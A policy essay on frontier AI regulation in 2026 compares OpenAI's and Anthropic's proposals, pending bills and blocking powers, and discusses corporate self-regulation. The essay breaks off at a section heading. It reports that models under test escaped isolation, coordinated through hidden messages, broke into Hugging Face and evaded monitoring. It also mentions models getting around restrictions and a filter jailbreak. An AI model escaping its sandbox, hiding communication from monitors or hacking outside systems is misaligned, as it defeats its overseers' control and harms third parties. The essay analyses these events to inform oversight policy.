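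It is unclear what should happen after a very bad result. Publishing the result would damage the developer's reputation, and a company that had ignored a written government warning would find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care. Khan thinks disclosure and liability together would work for most of the framework but are weakest against catastrophes, since a lawsuit cannot undo a pandemic. Khan still sees legitimate value in not putting a single government censor between a company and its release.

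Mowshowitz finds a time-limited test without a veto hard to argue against. He expects that if a result were alarming enough, security agencies and the White House would act with or without specific authority, and the major labs would cooperate. Ten days after OpenAI published the blueprint, the federal government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. The practical choice may therefore be between an improvised veto with few protections and one with clear criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's position, because an improvised veto could be less predictable than the licensing system the company wants to avoid.

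### From "minimal" burdens to "mandatory" rules

OpenAI's position has changed a good deal since the summer of 2025. That August, in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI (2025) told California that national frameworks could support safety tests that a state "simply cannot do". It asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the EU's Code of Practice. Both arrangements were voluntary. In its November post, OpenAI asked for "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers and doubted that typical regulation could do much about superintelligence.

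The blueprint was the largest step, because it moved frontier testing from voluntary to compulsory. It also came before the incident that drew the most attention to OpenAI's safety. OpenAI first disclosed on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). Eight days later, Altman said in Washington that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that the company had changed its approach after two of its agents went rogue.

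On 9 September Lehane asked for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. The word "mandatory" added little to the blueprint he cited as the path to such a law, but other parts of his request were new. The duty to report incidents that OpenAI proposed in June covered deployed models. In September Lehane called for notice to hacked companies that would also cover incidents during development and testing, and for a duty to monitor for misaligned behaviour. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support more state laws, including four Californian bills on subjects such as AI auditors and the screening of gene-synthesis orders. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and Lehane said it changed its position because of a recent jump in capabilities.

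OpenAI still wants strict duties for only a handful of labs, with startups, small developers and most open models largely left alone. Its 2025 request for minimal burdens was also about those groups, so the later position does not contradict it. OpenAI also still prefers one national rule to many state ones. Lehane's post does not ask for a power to block releases, and OpenAI has not explained how a government without that power would enforce the safety bars he wants for slowing or stopping development.

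The timing of the compulsory CAISI test is also open to question. The test would come only before public release, and the blueprint relies on periodic assessments for everything earlier. But Altman wrote in mid-September that older company frameworks focused mainly on releasing finished models and did not cover what happens during development, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI now writes safety cases before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly.

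The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which OpenAI has partly backed, covers models above a compute threshold and sets their developers' obligations by revenue and AI spending rather than by capability. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* says this is the first time the company has supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment, although OpenAI had proposed such a mandate itself in June. Large developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed organization would also judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

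A new under secretary of commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill's approach to pre-emption is closer to what Mowshowitz wanted. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the bill would override state law on three specific functions, whereas the earlier draft was much broader.

The bill went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

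## The case for a government power to block releases

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model that had done badly on a government test. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed that the government should be able to block such a release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the reasons in an accompanying essay. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

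### Why Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei still thinks Anthropic was right to support disclosure laws in 2025. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that later models might help people make biological weapons or might act against their developers' wishes, but it did not know what form these dangers would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. A detailed law written then would probably have created a lot of paperwork and missed the worst risks. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. When a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a law, which a legislature may take years to amend, than in a company's own policy.

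Disclosure laws required less foresight. Developers would publish their procedures and test results and report incidents, and lawmakers could use this evidence to write narrower rules once the dangers became clearer. Amodei thinks that point came with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser.

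This is strong evidence about cyber risk, but Anthropic's framework also covers biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The essay mostly says that those dangers may soon follow, which by Amodei's own earlier reasoning could be an argument for waiting. However, OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face made loss of control much less hypothetical. A law can also name a danger and specify who may act on it without fixing the tests in advance, which avoids much of the problem Amodei saw in 2024.

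Amodei also doubts that these rules will be enough for long. For now, he compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. If models become more like weaponizable nuclear material, a threat to humanity as a whole, he thinks governments may need more aggressive measures. His example is biology, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse than one caused by hackers. He doesn't say what the measures would be or what test result would justify them. OpenAI's two scenarios have a similar gap, but at a lower level of danger.

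### Who would have duties, and which ones

Anthropic's framework applies to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and annually earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one used in California, New York and Illinois. A company with $600 million in AI revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have none of the main duties in those states but all of them under Anthropic's framework. The spending test also covers a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold much.

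A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and says it "may make sense" to add a threshold based on capabilities, but it does not propose switching to one. Until the criteria changed, a small company that found a way to train a dangerous model with little computation would have no duties under the framework.

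The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three. Chemical weapons are not on the list, although Anthropic's own policy covers them.

A developer would have to test for each of the four risks, publish a safety framework and certify every year that it had followed the framework. It would publish a system card when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. At least every six months, it would also publish a risk report on all the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Anthropic says these reports should let an outsider reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. Within six months of the law's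 passage, an independent evaluator would have to start reviewing the reports and publishing its disagreements.

Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. But the theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which is not the case in California. Developers would also have to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff, test those defences by trying to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found.

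Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, though Anthropic suggests no percentage. Anthropic opposes pre-emption of state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework, and even then it would leave states free to regulate everything outside the specific functions the federal law covers.

### How a block would work

Anthropic is less certain about this part and offers lawmakers options to combine. In the main one, an agency reads the developer's system cards and risk reports and the evaluator's review, and looks for any of four violations:

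1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards working.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

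Several of the options would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour. The agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It might have to sue and let a judge impose the remedy. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, whoever made them, and a developer could challenge a remedy through fast-tracked court review.

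Suppose a developer releases a model in March, and in May the evaluator reports that people can get past the model's biological filters and that it then gives a novice significant help with a pathogen. The agency could ask a court to fine the company and restrict access until the filters work. If the danger were imminent, the agency might be able to restrict access at once, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The developer could argue that the agency had misread the evaluator's finding, or that it had ignored a rival whose equally capable model had failed the same way.

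If the evaluator was satisfied but the agency's own scientists were alarmed, the agency could act only if it showed that the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access. The protection against political favour therefore gives the evaluator a great deal of power, which is one reason Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and sometimes assign them. Anthropic also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluator's job. An agency that did both jobs could produce the finding that allows it to act. The limit on its discretion would then have little effect, so lawmakers would need to separate the two jobs.

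Timing is a more serious weakness. Amodei writes that the release of an unsafe model "should be blocked or reversed". But under the framework, the system card is due when the developer releases the model, and the evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly report. The agency has no fixed period to examine a new model before the public gets it. A dangerous model could be on sale for weeks before anyone made the finding that lets the agency act. OpenAI's blueprint is stricter on this point because it requires a government test before release. The two plans would work better together, with OpenAI's test first and Anthropic's remedies available if a model fails it.

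### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei wants AI regulation modeled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before airlines can fly a new type of airliner, its manufacturer must show the FAA that the design meets many standards. The wings must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. A full cabin must be able to evacuate within 90 seconds using half the exits. A failure that would bring the plane down must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance treats as roughly one in a billion per hour of flight. The FAA also approves the factory's production system, certifies each aircraft, and can ground a fleet if a danger appears later.

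The FAA has never had enough engineers to check all this itself, so the law lets it delegate. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, employees paid by the manufacturer approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA delegated most of the work, eventually including approval of MCAS, new flight-control software that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software also relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. A House committee later blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

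Amodei would let a government agency or government-authorized private organizations do the testing. Anthropic's rule that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer would make them more independent than Boeing's own staff. The rule would not prevent the other failure, in which a product changes after its safety assessment. Developers often keep training a model or adjust its filters, and under the framework they would decide for themselves whether a change was "material" enough to require a new system card.

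Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails from decades of data on similar parts, while nobody can say whether the chance that a given model contributes to a pandemic is one in a thousand or one in a million. Anthropic's framework doesn't define "significant risk." Unlike metal fatigue, hackers look for weak points, so a filter that passes every test in June may fail in July after someone publishes a new trick. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX, while frontier developers often release a new model within months of the last one.

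AI models also differ from airliners in the danger they can pose before release. An unfinished airliner in a hangar endangers few people, and its manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even for test flights. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any release. A regulator that took the comparison with aviation seriously would therefore want some control over testing and internal deployment, for which Anthropic's framework mainly requires reports.

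The most important difference is the burden of proof. A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner for passenger service until it has satisfied the FAA, while a developer under Anthropic's framework could release a model unless an agency established a violation. The framework is closer to US car regulation, which Amodei also mentions. Carmakers themselves certify that a new model meets federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect. That system is faster and gives officials fewer chances to favour particular companies, but some dangerous cars will reach the road before they are recalled, so the FAA's approach is better suited to a risk such as a pandemic.

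### The June order and the FRONTIER Act

The export-control order of 12 June was an improvised block. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

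According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five Democratic U.S. senators, officials and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days. Selected partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The order cited a national security concern that turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way past a model's filters. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes.

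Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to the British broadcaster LBC. This is plausible, since testers can usually find some way past a model's filters. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as still supporting a power to block releases, provided the legal process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's own framework would not have allowed the June order if the only basis was the government's view of a jailbreak.

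The senators worried that customers may choose Chinese models if they cannot predict when a model will disappear. They asked the administration what standards it used, which officials decided, and how a company could submit evidence or appeal.

The House's FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If one of the licensed organizations that assess the largest developers found such a risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.

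| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency, possibly only through a court | The commerce secretary | The Commerce Department |
| Grounds | One of four violations, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or evaluator | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for a provisional order | An undisclosed national security concern |
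| What it can stop | Further releases; in extreme cases, use of released models | Development, release or internal use | Access by foreign nationals; in practice, everyone's access |
| Duration | Until the developer corrects the violation | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; renewal of a final order needs a fresh finding | 18 days |
| How a developer can contest it | In court, with fast-tracked review | Fast-tracked hearing, then federal courts in Washington | Private negotiation |

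Each emergency order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to justify it at the hearing. Congress would receive a copy. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. No federal official could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This should discourage improvised blocks, though an official might still try to cite a different reason.

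The bill would be stronger than Anthropic's framework in an emergency, because it would reach internal use and even training, but weaker at other times. ARI, the advocacy group that wants compulsory audits, objects that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. If a model made a pandemic somewhat more likely over the next five years, the secretary might struggle to show that the risk was "imminent", as the bill requires for emergency action, although the expected harm could be enormous. Provisional orders also leave some room for abuse, because an order based on thin evidence could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June order, unless the developer won its hearing first.

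### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has tried to make testing before release compulsory. His July 2026 bill defines frontier models by capability, as models that show, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, the board would sit within the government's standards institute and would develop and periodically revise the tests used to determine which models count as frontier models.

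The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a covered model's weights, and the software to run it, 21 days before release. They would not have to wait for the agency to finish its tests or approve the model. The bill therefore solves a different problem from Anthropic's framework. Its definition of a covered model could include a cheap but dangerous model that fell below every compute threshold, but the government could not stop the release. The definition would also be hard to apply, because a developer would need to know what its model could do before it knew whether the law applied.

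By mid-September a group of senators was discussing stronger measures. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. This would give something to both critics of the state laws and supporters of a veto, but the talks had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

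On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### An international body that could slow development

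A national blocking power does little about developers in other countries, and some of the people who lead AI companies also want an international body. Sam Altman proposed one similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* added that such a body should let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety work and society can keep pace. Altman and Pachocki wrote the post a week after Anthropic made a similar statement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

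The two companies have different bodies in mind. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and adopt compatible safety rules, while each government keeps full authority at home. He hopes other countries will eventually meet the conditions and join. At a lunch with G7 leaders in June, he suggested areas of cooperation that would exclude China, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). A coalition without China could slow its own members, but they would probably agree to slow down only while they had a comfortable lead. The IAEA, by contrast, includes both China and Russia.

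At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Altman and Amodei both called for global cooperation on AI. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected a global approach. A global body could do little without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) identifies whether government should be the sole final referee as the main disagreement among the heads of the leading labs. OpenAI opposes a domestic veto over releases but wants an international body able to slow development. It can reasonably defend both positions, though they may seem at odds. A domestic veto would hold back American companies while foreign rivals carried on, whereas a worldwide slowdown would hold everyone back. A veto would also apply to each release, including many harmless ones, while a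 slowdown would be a rare decision about the whole field.

An international AI body would probably need national governments to enforce its decisions. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the Security Council, but it cannot close a reactor. That takes a national regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Similarly, if an international AI body called for a slowdown, the US government would need legal authority to make OpenAI comply. Otherwise the slowdown would be voluntary, and OpenAI itself says that commercial and national competition are hard to escape.

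OpenAI could accept a power that the government may use only in an emergency or after an international agreement, and still oppose routine approval of each model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come close to such a power. OpenAI has backed the bill's audits, but that does not commit it to the orders. To slow development, however, the government would have to restrict training and internal use, which would take more power over OpenAI than the release veto the company rejects.

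## The case that companies cannot regulate themselves

No American law on frontier AI lets an official stop a developer from training a model, so the developer decides whether to train it. Many critics think no company should have that choice, however much its staff care about safety. Their argument is about incentives and does not depend on anyone at the frontier labs being dishonest.

### Why good intentions may not be enough

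The argument begins with the financial pressure to release models quickly. A frontier developer spends billions of dollars before a model earns anything, and its investors expect the next model on time. That pressure would remain even if every rival agreed to wait, because the company would still have to explain the delay to its shareholders. OpenAI has been preparing for a stock-market listing, and Anthropic has issued a prospectus.

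The people who would suffer most from a developer's mistake are largely outside the company. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of after three more months of testing, would earn its developer an extra $2 billion but add a 5% chance of an accident that does $60 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $3 billion (5% of $60 billion), so waiting would be better overall if the early release has no other benefit. But a company that pays for little of the damage makes more money by releasing the model now.

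Outsiders would struggle to notice such a choice, because the company holds most of the evidence. In September 2026, Axios revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved, for example by getting around their restrictions or trying to avoid monitoring. The public had known of dozens, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). Most of the incidents investigated by then had caused no known real-world harm, but outsiders could not question that before the number became public.

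Finally, companies write their own rules and choose who checks their compliance. A developer that finds a precaution too expensive can remove it from its safety framework, and the White House accord leaves each signatory to set its own internal standards and hire its own auditor. So a company has a reason to skip an expensive precaution and a fair chance of doing so without breaking any rule.

Companies also have reasons to be careful. Customers may leave after an accident, good researchers may go elsewhere, and a model that attacks its developer's own network harms the developer. The case against self-regulation is therefore strongest where a precaution is burdensome, the harm would fall on other people, and outsiders can't see whether the company took the precaution. If the critics are right, we should expect companies to mostly keep promises that take little effort or are easy to check,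 and to weaken the ones that would delay their progress by months.

Even if companies cannot regulate themselves, a government would not necessarily do better. Officials know less about the models than the companies do, and they have their own reasons to hurry, such as economic growth and competition with China. The critics differ widely in how much they trust governments, which partly explains why they want such different remedies.

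### Regulation, lawsuits and resignations as remedies

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wants governments to set the rules. Alex Pascal, another critic of self-regulation, wants both regulation and legal liability, so that developers pay for the harm they cause. Liability directly addresses the second step of the argument. In the example above, a company liable for the whole accident would face an expected cost of $3 billion for a gain of $2 billion, so it would wait.

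Liability works less well for the largest dangers, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose that the early release instead adds a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 trillion, and that the company is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is now $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), so it still gains by releasing early. Liability is therefore a good remedy for accidents a developer could afford to pay for, but disasters such as pandemics need rules that apply beforehand.

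Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. He alleged that the company had designed and sold ChatGPT negligently, misrepresented its safety and failed to warn people of its dangers. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT.

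The motion relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures about models that got past their restraints. Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". That objection is fair, since an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to carry on. A state judge would also have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail for a frontier model without help from a technical agency. Consumer law seems better suited to the claims about children and misleading marketing than to the question of when a company may train its next model.

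Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped to make modern AI possible, wants the people who build frontier models to stop. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addresses researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. He argues that shareholders, profit and the race with rivals constrain the companies' chief executives, and that safety work inside the labs sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He doubts that enough regulation will arrive in time, even though the companies are asking for it.

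Bengio also writes that for years he played down warnings about AI because he loved his work and could not face the idea that it might do harm. If he is right that this is common, a lab's staff may sincerely judge a model safe partly because they want to keep working on it, and outside checks would help even if no one were committing fraud.

Leaving has a drawback, which Bengio partly concedes. Employees have far more information and resources than the public, and some use them to make models safer. If the most worried people leave, the remaining staff may be less inclined to object to a risky launch. But Amodei's story about recruits suggests that companies will change some practices to attract researchers, so the threat of leaving might have more effect than actual departures. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is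 safe by design, and he would like some of these researchers to join organisations like it.

Bengio has not given up on public rules. That October, he and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to report breaches publicly (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Compulsory reporting would reduce companies' control over information, and a government could introduce it without waiting for a better way to measure capability.

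### How companies kept their promises of 2023 and 2024

The most careful test of a voluntary promise examined the commitments AI companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple the following summer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

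The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The companies that joined the Forum were already the most involved in frontier safety, so this gap does not mean that joining made them keep more promises.

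A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that it had broken one. This matters most for protecting model weights, the commitment with the lowest average score. Eleven companies got zero, and the average was 17%. (The study also gives it as 22.9%, but the individual scores are too low for that.) A company with excellent security might reasonably say little about it. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for offering rewards to people who report flaws. This score is better evidence of whether companies kept their commitment, because such a reward works only if people hear about it. Half of the companies showed no sign of offering one for their AI systems.

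The results only partly fit the critics' prediction. Every company published what its models could do, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share private information with the government's AI safety institute, now CAISI. But a reward programme for reported flaws costs a large company very little, and half of the companies still had no visible programme. That neglect looks more like the result of nobody checking than of companies protecting their profits. Vague wording didn't help either. For instance, signatories promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without saying what that would involve.

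The next promises were more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France early the next year. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that level.

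The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the signatories, reported that most had not kept every part of the promise by the February 2025 deadline. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that fell short. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, now includes documents from Meta and xAI, but an assessment in July 2026 still recommended that Mistral publish a full framework.

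Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. They accept that such scores may be natural in a young field. Their more damaging finding is that the commitments are often too vague for a reader to predict what a company will do or to tell later whether it did it.

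The central Seoul promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous, is therefore very hard to score. It is also often hard to tell whether a framework has changed how a company works. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answer. The institute's next assessment, eight months later, found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. The company may have changed course in between, but a survey answer is weak evidence either way.

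### Whether promises to pause became weaker

A frontier developer would sacrifice more by keeping a promise to stop than by keeping any other, so such promises are the best test of the critics' case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach a danger threshold, in some cases because of what competitors might do.

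The index appeared in July 2026 and used evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. Mistral, which got an F, objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models.

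Grades depend on the graders' standards, but readers can check the claim about pauses against the policies. The claim is correct for Anthropic, which replaced its earlier promise to pause with one that depends on its competitors. The change at OpenAI is smaller. Its framework still requires a halt at the Critical level, but a clause added in April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

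Both changes have a serious defence. If a careful company pauses and a careless one does not, the careless one reaches the frontier first, and the pause may have made the world less safe. Amodei's complaint that fixed requirements took up effort without reducing the worst risks is also a fair reason to revise a policy. But the argument about competitors would apply to almost any expensive precaution. It also supports the critics' main point, since a promise that a company will keep only if its rivals do the same can't replace a rule that binds them all.

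Other revisions strengthened the policies. Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. Anthropic now commits to outside audits and publishes regular Risk Reports, and Meta describes its threats in more detail than before. The index gives the companies credit for most of these changes. Developers have promised to examine and disclose more, but have kept more freedom to continue whatever they find. The argument about incentives would lead one to expect roughly this, although a few documents from a handful of companies can't show that incentives were the cause.

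In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated R&D. Its old promise would have required a pause unless its safeguards were adequate, but its current policy lets it continue in most circumstances if it explains its reasoning. Investors and the public got a disclosure when they might once have expected a pause, though the comparison is rough because the company has also redefined the threshold.

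### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way onto the internet, left messages for one another in a system for distributing software packages, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it should never have happened.

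Some OpenAI staff saw parts of the problem as early as late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the people on duty decided not to stop the test. In early July, after the agents' activity crashed the software system, OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message board.

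OpenAI also ran these tests without automated monitors that would probably have helped. It already used such monitors to read the models' written reasoning during many training runs and during most of its staff's coding work. The company later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Instead, OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

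This incident is mainly evidence that a regulator may not learn of a problem from a company's leaders. For several weeks, only people inside OpenAI could have known that the models were escaping, and those who noticed did not tell the right colleagues. A regulator that relied on the company's leaders would not have learned of the escapes, because the leaders didn't know either. The incident is not clear evidence that OpenAI put profit before safety. The company blames how it escalated and responded to early signs, and a slow bureaucracy with no competitors could make the same mistake.

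The outside investigation had a similar limit. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. They published 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the weeks in May and June when staff saw the first signs. Those weeks matter more for judging whether a company acts on warnings.

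OpenAI deserves some credit for what it did afterwards. It established on 20 July that its models were connected to the break-in, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly the next day. Its later report includes much that a company would prefer to hide, such as evidence that training had sometimes rewarded models for breaking into the systems around them. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

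The outside consequences were mostly political and legal. On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill cites the incident as an example of why large developers need a technical means of restraining their systems. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

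### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

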